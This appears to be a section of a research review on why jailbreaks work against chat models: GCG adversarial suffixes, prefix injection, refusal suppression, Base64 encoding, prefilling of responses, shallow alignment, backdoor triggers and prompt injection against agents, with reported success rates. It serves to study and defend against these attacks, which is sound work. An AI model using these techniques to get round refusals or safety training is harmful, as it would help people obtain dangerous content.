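The most direct attempt to measure the reward term comes from Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*. They take the implied reward of a response to be the logarithm of its trained probability divided by its probability under a reference model. The reward gap of a prompt is then the implied reward of a harmless response $y^+$ minus that of a harmful response $y^-$:

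$$\Delta(x)=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

This gap is the reward term with its sign reversed and $\beta$ absorbed into the scale. In the worked example, the gap is 6 for the bare request. It stays at 6 with the suffix that raises the base term and falls to 1 with the suffix that weakens the reward term. Xie and colleagues call the reward misspecified when the gap is close to zero or negative.

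They computed the reward gap for suffixed prompts aimed at Vicuna-13B and compared it with the target loss, which GCG minimises. They scored each measure by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success ahead of a randomly chosen failure. The reward gap scored 0.97 and the target loss 0.82. Prompts with a negative gap almost always succeeded, while many prompts with a very low target loss failed.

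At face value, this result suggests that successful suffixes weaken the reward term. If they worked only by raising the base term, the gap would stay the same and could not be used to tell successful suffixes from failed ones. However, there are several reasons to discount the result.

The comparison with target loss favours the gap. Target loss depends only on the probability of the harmful text, while the gap also includes the probability of a harmless response, which for a harmful request is typically a refusal. Xie and colleagues counted successes by keyword matching, which gives an advantage to any measure that includes the probability of a refusal. It would be fairer to compare the gap with the trained model's own log-odds, which involve no reference model. If those log-odds separated successes from failures equally well, the 0.97 would not be evidence about which term had changed.

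A second problem is that Xie and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the reference model, whereas Vicuna-13B is derived from a larger model. If a suffix raised the base term in the larger model but had no effect on the smaller one, the formula would count the change as a fall in the reward gap. This is plausible because suffixes transfer unreliably between the two sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

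The choice of suffixes also matters. Some came from a search that minimised the reward gap itself, so it is no surprise that their gaps fell. All of them came from methods that, unlike GCG, favour readable text, and some read as ordinary instructions, such as a request to answer in another language.

Xie and colleagues earlier tested five models, each with a planted backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model answer harmful requests. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger, about 40% with another model's trigger, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. The set-up partly explains this result, because the model itself had written the test's harmful responses after seeing its trigger. The implied reward of a model's own responses, averaged over many samples, is a KL divergence from the reference model, so it can't be negative.

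On Llama 2 Chat, suffixes lowered the gap, but it stayed positive on every request, even though a few attacks succeeded. This is consistent with the decomposition, because a suffix can succeed without reversing the reward term when the base term already favours compliance. In the worked example, both suffixes succeed 73% of the time with a positive gap. Overall, the measurements make a weakened reward term the more likely explanation for readable suffixes on Vicuna, but they do not settle the question for GCG suffixes.

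Razin and colleagues give one reason why the reward term might be fragile. Using the same data and six small language models, they compared implied rewards with explicit reward models, which calculate a score from the network's internal state. The implied rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The team attributes the lower accuracy to dependence on particular tokens. Training that raises the reward of one response may have no effect on the reward of a reworded version, or even lower it. Penalising one way of starting a harmful answer may therefore do little to discourage another. This is only indirect evidence about suffixes, because the study reworded responses, whereas suffixes change the prompt.

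### Proofs that a successful prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the trained model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is what the ill-behaved source has before any prompt, and safety training may have made it tiny. After a prompt $s$ the weights change according to how well each source predicts that prompt:

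$$\log\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)}=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved source shifts the weight towards it, and the model's next sentence follows.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. The ill-behaved source must score below some negative number $\gamma$ on a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1, whatever prompt comes before. The two sources must also stay distinguishable: in text drawn from the ill-behaved source, each further sentence must favour that source by more than a fixed amount $d$ on average, measured in log-probability. (Wolf and colleagues write this amount as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of reward training.) Then for any $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt of

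$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's expected score is below $\gamma+\epsilon$. Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about $7/d$ sentences. For Llama models and behaviours such as agreeableness, the team estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, and $\epsilon=0.1$, three sentences are enough.

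The proof finds its prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved source, so the prompt is ordinary text that exhibits the bad behaviour, and its length is measured in sentences. The theorem doesn't guarantee that twenty tokens of gibberish will work. A gibberish string could in principle have the same effect if it were much likelier under the ill-behaved source than under the other, but someone would have to measure that. In experiments that stay close to the proof, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express a negative behaviour, sampled sentences from the copy, and fed them to the original, which took on the behaviour after a few sentences.

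The theorem also fits the competing-objectives hypothesis only loosely. Both sources in the mixture are parts of the trained model, not the language-modelling and safety objectives. The mixture describes context contamination, in which text added to the prompt changes what kind of text seems likely to follow. However, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $d$ was about five times smaller in a pretrained model than in the chat model. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

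Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, allow the attacker less freedom. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a harmful task, and a query, which is the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the query. This suits suffixes, which leave the request in place, and one of their examples of an acceptable prompt ends in random characters. They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers among the model's possible outputs. They also assume that the attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers by a distance $\epsilon$ towards the harmful region. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

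$$1-\gamma_s\bigl(1-\Phi(a+\sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ grows with the number of harmful answers. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how densely training packs models into the region that the attacker cannot reach. If training does this well, $\gamma_s$ is large, the bound can drop below zero, and the theorem promises nothing.

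A theory of suffixes has to explain how far a short string can shift the answers, but Su and colleagues assume this. Their theorem, like that of Wolf and colleagues, therefore shows that some successful prompt exists under certain conditions but doesn't explain why GCG strings succeed.

Su and colleagues' explanation of why harmful answers survive training is closer to the competing-objectives hypothesis. They attribute it to the penalty for departing from the earlier model, which is the source of the base term. For harmful training prompts, they changed the penalty to compare the trained model with the earlier model given a reminder to follow ethical standards. This makes the base term favour refusal more. In models trained by preference optimisation, the change cut GCG's success rate from 53.0% to 47.5% on the HarmBench benchmark and from 47% to 38% on 100 AdvBench requests. These reductions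 are modest, so either the base term contributes little to GCG's success or a one-line reminder hardly changes the term, and success rates alone don't show which.

### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look inside the network. They treat the prompt as a list of vectors that can vary smoothly, and ask which small changes would move the model from refusing towards answering without changing how it interprets the harmful request. They call these changes refusal-escape directions. In a simplified notation, each one has the form

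$$R=P_{\perp}\bigl(J^{*}Y\bigr)$$

$Y$ is a direction in the network's final state that separates answering from refusing. $J^{*}$ maps $Y$ back through the network to the input, giving the change to the prompt that most increases the tendency to answer. $P_{\perp}$ then removes any part of that change that would alter the model's representation of harm. If refusal depended only on that representation, $P_{\perp}$ would remove the entire change.

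Chen and colleagues prove that the remainder splits exactly into contributions from the network's operations (normalisation, attention, feed-forward blocks and residual connections) and a "terminal" contribution. This last is the part of the final decision to answer or refuse that the model's assessment of harm does not explain.

Chen and colleagues also prove a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. To remove every escape direction across a region of harmful prompts, the attention and feed-forward blocks would together have to compute one particular smooth function there. If two functions of this type agree on a small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. So if harmless prompts in that wider region need different behaviour, no single set of weights can meet both requirements exactly. They do not prove that any real model meets the condition, and they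 accept that a defence might only need to make escape directions weak, which the theorem does not rule out.

Unlike the existence proofs, this work includes data on GCG suffixes. The team studied five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and five attacks, with 100 successful examples for each pairing of model and attack. They lengthened each harmful prompt with blank vectors to match its jailbreak version, then moved in a straight line from the lengthened prompt to the jailbreak. Adding the blank positions alone exposed an escape direction that had been zero before. Along the line, escape directions accounted for almost all of the local movement towards answering, and the terminal contribution pointed towards answering most consistently.

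Some of this follows from the definitions. Chen and colleagues chose the harm-reading direction so that the escape direction would be zero for the original prompt, and the harm-reading direction has no component at the blank positions. A suffix that leaves the request intact changes only those positions, so it can't affect the reading of harm as they define it, and escape directions must account for all of the movement. The consistent role of the terminal contribution is more informative, because the set-up doesn't guarantee it.

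Chen and colleagues suggest that the terminal contribution helps to explain competing-objectives attacks, which would steer the model through something other than its interpretation of the request. But an influence that bypasses the model's interpretation of harm could just as well come from a suppressed refusal signal or a hidden instruction as from text prediction. In log-odds terms, it could belong to either the base term or the reward term. The team analysed only successful jailbreaks, so the terminal contribution might be just as strong for suffixes that fail.

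## Experiments on prompts and response openings

Wei and colleagues could not see the probabilities inside the commercial models they tested in spring 2023, so they changed the wording of prompts and counted harmful answers. Their hypothesis depends heavily on how a response begins. Later researchers had open models and could test that part of it directly by writing the opening themselves.

### The prompt experiments of 2023

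Wei and colleagues tried 30 kinds of prompt on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main test set had 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They read every response and marked it as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear.

Two of the prompts were their main examples of competing objectives: the order to begin with a cheerful phrase, which they call prefix injection, and the ban on the usual words of refusal, which they call refusal suppression. Each had a control: the first replaced the cheerful phrase with "Hello!", and the second inverted the rules, for instance by advising the model to consider apologising. These are the shares of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer:

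| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with "Hello!" | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with inverted rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the two GPT models to start with "Hello!" did little to break refusals, so obeying a harmless formatting instruction isn't enough, and the content of the phrase matters. The numbers are small, though. On GPT-4, the cheerful phrase worked on seven requests and "Hello!" on two. Unlike "Hello!", the cheerful phrase also states that the model will do as asked. It might work because refusals rarely follow such text, or because it acts as an instruction to adopt a compliant attitude, and this control can't separate the two explanations.

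The inverted rules are a weaker control because they push the model towards refusing. The bare request is a fairer baseline, and refusal suppression beat it on all three models.

Prefix injection's zero success rate against Claude is hard to interpret. In the one response to this attack that Wei and colleagues print, Claude apologises and never writes the requested phrase. If that was typical, the attack failed at its first step, and the experiment doesn't show how text prediction would have affected what came after the phrase.

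In the same data, GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests encoded in Base64, and Claude answered none. When Wei and colleagues also asked for the answers in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. They take this as a sign that the partly written response affects whether the model refuses.

The strongest prompt, which combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 and several other devices, succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. Wei and colleagues then tried it on 317 further requests, which GPT-4 had generated and which both models refused when asked plainly. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the data. The prompt clearly worked on these too, succeeding on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. But because it includes Base64, it draws on mismatched generalisation as well as competing objectives, and Wei and colleagues did not run the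 two simple prompts on the larger set. The results on that set are therefore less useful than the paper's other success rates for telling its two hypotheses apart, even though they are better supported.

Experimenters could run the controls because a readable prompt has parts with known meanings, which they can swap or invert. A GCG suffix has no such parts. It also contains no explicit request, so the first step of the explanation for prefix injection, that the model obeys a harmless instruction, may not apply to it. The second step, that a model tends to continue once it has begun to agree, doesn't depend on how the agreement came about, and researchers can test it separately.

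### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a reason why the second step might hold. They call safety alignment shallow when training has changed the model mainly over the first few tokens of its responses. To measure this, they took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the same text to a chat model and to its pretrained base, and compared the two models' predictions at every position in the answer:

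$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chat model, $\pi_0$ the base model, $x$ the request and $y_{<k}$ the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. $D_k$ is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline on ordinary instructions, and this result extends that finding to harmful answers. Some of the early difference may come from chat training teaching the model to sound like an assistant, which also changes how responses start.

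The result connects directly to the log-odds of compliance. The logarithm of a response's trained probability over its base probability is a sum across positions:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_k\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_0(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Where the two models make nearly the same predictions, the terms are close to zero, so in a shallowly aligned model most of the reward term comes from the first few tokens. If a response gets past those tokens without refusing, little of the safety penalty is left, and the rest follows the base model's tendencies. Text prediction can then outweigh safety without having become any stronger. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case in which training makes the first token of a harmful answer impossible but leaves the remainder certain once that token is present. The complete answer has probability zero, but the model will finish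 it for anyone who supplies the first token.

They also ran the test in reverse, by writing a refusal opening for base models that had had no safety training. These are the shares of the 330 requests that then got a harmful answer:

| Opening written for the model | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
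| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without a prewritten opening. An opening of about five words made a base model about as safe as a chat model on this benchmark, because the base model had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of making such openings likely and changing nothing else. Llama 2 Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

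Qi and colleagues argue that standard training methods do little to teach a model more than the shortcut of starting with a refusal. People who write example responses don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored only on responses it generates, and a model that reliably starts with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings that would be penalized.

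Fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak penalty on later ones, the rate reached only 4.6%. For Gemma, the rate was 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9% with the penalties. This is better evidence than the divergence curve because the experiment intervened on the first tokens directly, and protecting them preserved nearly all the refusals.

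Shallowness is not inevitable, although *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as a known property of current models. The paper trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. This model differs from a version without that training throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. The difference fades after the decision, so the rest of the response still follows the older tendencies.

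### Prefilling and recovery training

If the opening of a response determines whether the model complies, writing that opening for the model should be enough to make it comply. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama 2 Chat's responses with the first tokens of harmful answers. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty, compared with almost zero without prefilling. Although the rate levelled off, the model did not necessarily recover and refuse in the remaining cases, because even the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of these requests. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also found that success rose with the length of the prefilled text.

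The behavior of large recent models can depend even more on how their responses begin. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports tests by the safety research group FAR.AI on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer.

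Qi and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model practised refusing at once. Otherwise it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to break off into the refusal. Ordinary instructions in the mix preserved its other abilities. The table gives attack success rates before and after this recovery training:

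| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

GCG became much less effective, which suggests that its suffixes had relied partly on shallow alignment. But prefilling almost stopped working, while GCG kept half its success rate on the same requests. A short calculation shows why that is awkward for the forced-opening reading. Let $A$ mean that the response starts with an affirmative opening, and $H$ that it goes on to a harmful answer:

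$$P(H)=P(A)\,P(H\mid A)+\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)\,P(H\mid \text{not }A)$$

According to the forced-opening reading, a suffix changes only $P(A)$. The success rate is then a weighted average of $P(H\mid A)$ and $P(H\mid \neg A)$, which the suffix can't affect, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Prefilling estimates $P(H\mid A)$, and $P(H\mid \neg A)$ is close to zero because Llama 2 Chat practically never answers these requests when it starts in its usual way. The prefilling rate should therefore be a ceiling for any suffix. Before recovery training, GCG's success rate of 36.5% was below every prefilling rate, as this reading predicts. After recovery training, GCG reached 18.4%, at least four times the predicted ceiling.

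On the retrained model, suffixes seem to do something besides producing the opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues likewise found that many GCG suffixes still helped when the opening was already in place. One weakness of the calculation is that the prefilled text came from the harmful answers themselves, whereas GCG aims for a phrase like "Sure, here is". Recovery training may have protected the model better against openings taken from harmful answers, in which case the true ceiling is higher than 4.5%. Half of the safety training also consisted of ordinary immediate refusals, so some of the decline in GCG's success may not come from deeper alignment.

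The recovery is also less thorough than it appears from the prefilling rates. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* shows that harmful continuations still rank among the model's twenty most likely next tokens, below the refusal. This training seems to rank a refusal above the model's old predictions and leave most of them in place.

### Where refusal breaks

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined what happens inside the network during prefilling. The main experiments used four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (SmolLM2, Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5). Kwon began each response with "Sure, here is". Refusal of harmful requests fell from at least 98% to 5% or less on three of the models, and from 63% to 0% on SmolLM2. On the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, it fell from 100% to 15%.

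Kwon first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state, to tell harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the prompt. The probe separated them almost perfectly. Requests that the models answered under prefilling scored about as harmful as requests they refused. Kwon points out that part of this result is guaranteed, because the prefilled words come after the prompt and can't alter its states. The measurement also shows that the models represented the harm in the requests they went on to answer.

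The next experiment looked for the place where refusal could be restored. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon added the probe's harm direction to the internal states at different response positions, all in the same middle layer:

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal under prefilling |
|---|---|
| First half of the response | 42% |
| Whole response | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

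The "first half" here means the prefilled words and about seven generated tokens. Adding the direction only to generated tokens restored at most 3%. Refusal therefore breaks at the opening and just after it. This window is short but longer than one token, which fits Qi and colleagues' work. Random directions of the same size restored 14% on average in a closely related test, so part of the effect is general disruption.

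A fuller version of the same intervention worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's early response states when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference during prefilling. On requests not used to measure this difference, the refusal rate rose from about zero to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of equal size. On Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with the measured difference and 2% with the random change.

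The failure occurs at a particular point in the response, but Kwon found no single component responsible for refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused plain harmful requests when any one attention head was switched off. Deng and colleagues did find individual heads that affected refusal, but they measured them under a jailbreak, when the model was already close to the boundary between refusing and complying. With a plain request, the model is much farther from that boundary, so losing one head may not be enough to make it comply.

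Kwon's attention experiment bears most directly on text prediction. Kwon blocked attention from the early response tokens to the prefilled opening and, as a control, removed an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. In the chat model, blocking attention to the opening reduced the share of responses with harmful content from 51% to 18% and raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%. Under the control, these rates were 50% and 1%. Blocking attention to the opening later in the response had no effect.

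Kwon then repeated this on the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so no trained refusal to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. A 7-billion-parameter base model behaved the same way. With or without safety training, the opening evidently keeps a harmful response going because each token ordinarily depends on the text before it. The chat model differed mainly in what replaced the harmful continuation. It moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

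This is good evidence for the second step of Wei and colleagues' account, in which language modelling favours continuing what the response has begun. However, it comes from small models, and on the 7-billion-parameter chat model the cut did not cleanly restore refusals. Kwon did not test suffixes. A suffix changes the prompt, including the state at the prompt's last token, where the probe measures harm, so the finding of an intact harm signal doesn't carry over to suffixes. The finding about continuation might, and experiments that block a suffix's influence while the response is prefilled test that more directly.

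### Responses that agree and then refuse

Ben-Tov and colleagues documented that some responses to GCG suffixes start with agreement and end in refusal. The forced-opening reading doesn't imply that an affirmative opening guarantees compliance, so these responses only mean that $P(H\mid A)$ in the equation above is below one. Kwon likewise found that Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of harmful requests after "Sure, here is".

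When Kwon prefilled responses to harmful requests with "Sure, here is a poem about", none of the responses contained harmful instructions and hardly any were refusals. With "Sure, here is" alone, 47% contained harmful instructions. Words of agreement therefore don't produce a harmful answer if they commit the model to something else, which supports Zou and colleagues' decision to make their target restate the request.

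How strongly the opening commits the model to answering also matters. Adding the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a bare "Sure,", but in no more than 12% after a long opening that promised a detailed guide. With the noncommittal opening "I understand you're asking", the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The probe gave a refused request a higher harm score than an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance.

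Seventy requests is a small sample, but the results suggest a balance between the harm the model detects in a request and how strongly the opening commits it to complying. The harm still affects the outcome when that commitment is weak, but a strong commitment outweighs it. An opening that worked like a switch would not produce this pattern. The balance is close to what competing objectives would predict for a response already under way, but it doesn't show what a suffix does before the first token.

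Models sometimes agree to a request and then evade it, which probably also explains part of the gap that Tan and colleagues found between success rates based on refusal phrases and those based on GPT-4o's judgements. This behaviour may be more common in models that reason before answering, since the text the user sees is no longer the first thing they write.

### Suffixes against the models of 2026

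Research on the mechanism still relies on old models. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tested GCG on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Vicuna from 2023. On Llama 2, strings optimised to go before the request succeeded about 35% of the time, and strings optimised to go after it about 40%. A string placed before the request can change how the network encodes it, which a suffix can't do, but this apparently didn't help the search.

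The closest public test of suffixes on recent commercial models involves a different task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to find suffixes on the small open model Qwen3-4B and tested them on other models. The suffixes succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on the far larger Qwen3-235B, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

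These results fit the earlier evidence that suffixes transfer poorly between model families. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because an agent can follow a planted instruction without overcoming any training against harmful requests. They also don't show how well a suffix optimized directly on the commercial models would work. Outsiders can't run that search because GCG needs a model's gradients, which they can't obtain for closed models.

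Jailbreak results differ widely among the leading models of 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack it ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke easily. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts from even the most successful family of attacks, but still produced 1,315 harmful completions. The study also collected 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, which faced only half as many families of attack.

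None of these figures measures adversarial suffixes separately. Nor do the measures from the Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 system cards that VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes. Anthropic's card gives success rates over campaigns of 200 adaptive attempts, and OpenAI's gives resistance to attempted jailbreaks. These public results don't show how well a suffix optimised against refusal would work on the strongest chat models of 2026.

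Even a success rate for suffix attacks alone would need careful interpretation as evidence of how the attacks work. A commercial service may put separate classifiers around the model, and these can block an attack that would have worked on the model itself. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so the scores for the two groups are not fully comparable.

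Robustness also depends on the subject of the request. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A low attack success rate on weapons requests is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists the broader mix of harmful requests on which researchers have studied GCG.

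## Comparisons between differently trained models

If suffixes exploit a conflict that training creates, changing the training should change how well the suffixes work. Released chat models are a poor test of this because they differ in size, data and red-teaming as well as training method. Small models that researchers train from scratch allow cleaner comparisons.

### Attacks on an artificial grammar

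Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained models of about three million parameters on an invented language. Each input has two task tokens followed by 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token stands for a rule that replaces every text token with a specific other token, and the correct output is the text after both replacements. The task tokens represent verbs such as "design", and the text tokens represent objects such as "cycle" or "bomb". Neither is unsafe by itself. The text comes from one of two branches of a grammar. Eight of ten tasks are forbidden for text from one branch, but only two are forbidden for text from the other.

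The models first learned the language and the rules. Safety fine-tuning then taught them to answer forbidden inputs with only a "null" token, the counterpart of a refusal, and to keep performing allowed tasks. Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety fine-tuning. Supervised training only raises the probability of the null answer. Preference optimisation and a method called unlearning also lower the probability of the forbidden output.

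Because the team had designed the language, it could simulate each kind of attack separately. For competing objectives, it put an allowed task and a forbidden one in the same input, or mixed text from the two branches, so that following instructions conflicted with refusing. For mismatched generalisation, it used task tokens that were missing from the safety data but had the same function as tokens in that data, much as a harmful request in a rare language means the same as one in English. For adversarial attacks, it appended vectors to the text and adjusted them by gradient descent until the model produced the forbidden output. This attack is the closest counterpart of a GCG suffix, though the search is less constrained because the vectors don't have to match real tokens.

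To find out what safety training had changed, the team examined the feed-forward blocks in the last layers. Let $W$ be a block's input weights before safety fine-tuning, $\Delta W$ the change that fine-tuning made to them, and $a$ the internal state entering the block. Then

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+\Delta W\,a$$

and $\Delta W\,a$ is what safety training adds at that point. This term was large for forbidden inputs and close to zero for allowed ones. It pointed mostly in directions that $W$ could hardly produce, which moved forbidden inputs into a cluster of their own. Scaling up $\Delta W$ made the supervised models more resistant to jailbreaks without harming their work on allowed inputs, which is evidence that this change causes the refusals.

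When any of these kinds of attack succeeded, $\Delta W\,a$ was about as small as for an allowed input, so these layers computed nearly what they would have computed without safety training. In log-odds terms, the reward term had shrunk. This was true even of the jailbreaks the team had built to represent competing objectives. If the refusal mechanism had been fully active but outweighed by a stronger tendency, $\Delta W\,a$ should have stayed large.

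The result is evidence against strict competition, but the simulation leaves out much of what Wei and colleagues described. It sets two instructions against each other and has no equivalent of an affirmative opening that text prediction then continues. The mixed inputs also contain allowed material, which in itself makes them somewhat similar to allowed inputs. That objection doesn't apply to the appended vectors, which left the forbidden task and text unchanged.

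Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe requests in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. They could not isolate $\Delta W$ in Llama 2, because Meta has not released a version with instruction training but no safety training.

The simulated jailbreaks also allow a comparison of training methods on identical data. These are the models' accuracies at producing the forbidden output, for the stronger of two fine-tuning runs with each method:

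| Safety training | Plain forbidden input | Allowed and forbidden task together | Mixed text | Task missing from safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference optimisation | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Preference optimisation helped a great deal when the input contained a forbidden task in familiar form, but very little when the attack used mixed text or a task that the safety data didn't cover.

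The first column is hard to interpret because all three models also scored at least 99.6% at giving the null answer to plain forbidden inputs. The two accuracies add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe the same freely generated outputs. The models may have been given the correct earlier tokens at each step during scoring. In that case, the table measures something close to prefilling, and the high figure for supervised training would be another sign of shallow alignment.

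### Preference optimisation and learning by example

Larger models show a similar contrast, but the comparison isolates its cause less well. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* covers 13 open chat models. Six (two sizes each of Gemma and Llama 2 Chat, and two versions of Starling-7B) had safety training by preference optimisation, which here includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. The others, such as Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco, had learned mainly by imitating example responses. The team ran GCG on 25 varied harmful requests and used a trained classifier to judge the answers. They reported how many percentage points a suffix added to the rate of harmful answers, compared with the same requests without a suffix.

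Suffixes transferred poorly to all six preference-optimised models. Some suffixes optimised on Vicuna transferred to Koala-7B, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but OpenChat-3.5 mostly resisted them even though it had no preference training for safety. Optimising suffixes directly on the preference-optimised models was also hard. On Llama 2 13B Chat, three suffixes added an average of 4 points, all of it due to one suffix. After 100 steps of the search, suffixes had added nothing on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling-7B-beta, but at least 40 points on most of the models aligned by imitation.

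For one of those models, the team fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on responses written by Llama 2 7B Chat, to see whether the copy would inherit the original's resistance. It learned to refuse plain harmful requests and gave fewer harmful answers than Starling-7B-beta across five safety benchmarks, but suffixes quickly got it to comply. So two models can start from the same base and refuse the same plain requests, but respond very differently to a suffix. The training prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and probably included few attempts to get around a refusal.

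In the study's one matched comparison, the team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same human-preference dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by direct preference optimisation. GCG broke both versions about equally fast and equally often, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that preference optimisation itself protects models. The team suggests that the model or the dataset may have been too small for preference optimisation to work properly. That is possible, but the apparent advantage of preference optimisation still comes only from comparing models that differ in many other ways. Llama 2 Chat, for instance, had extensive human red-teaming, while Vicuna had no dedicated safety training of this kind.

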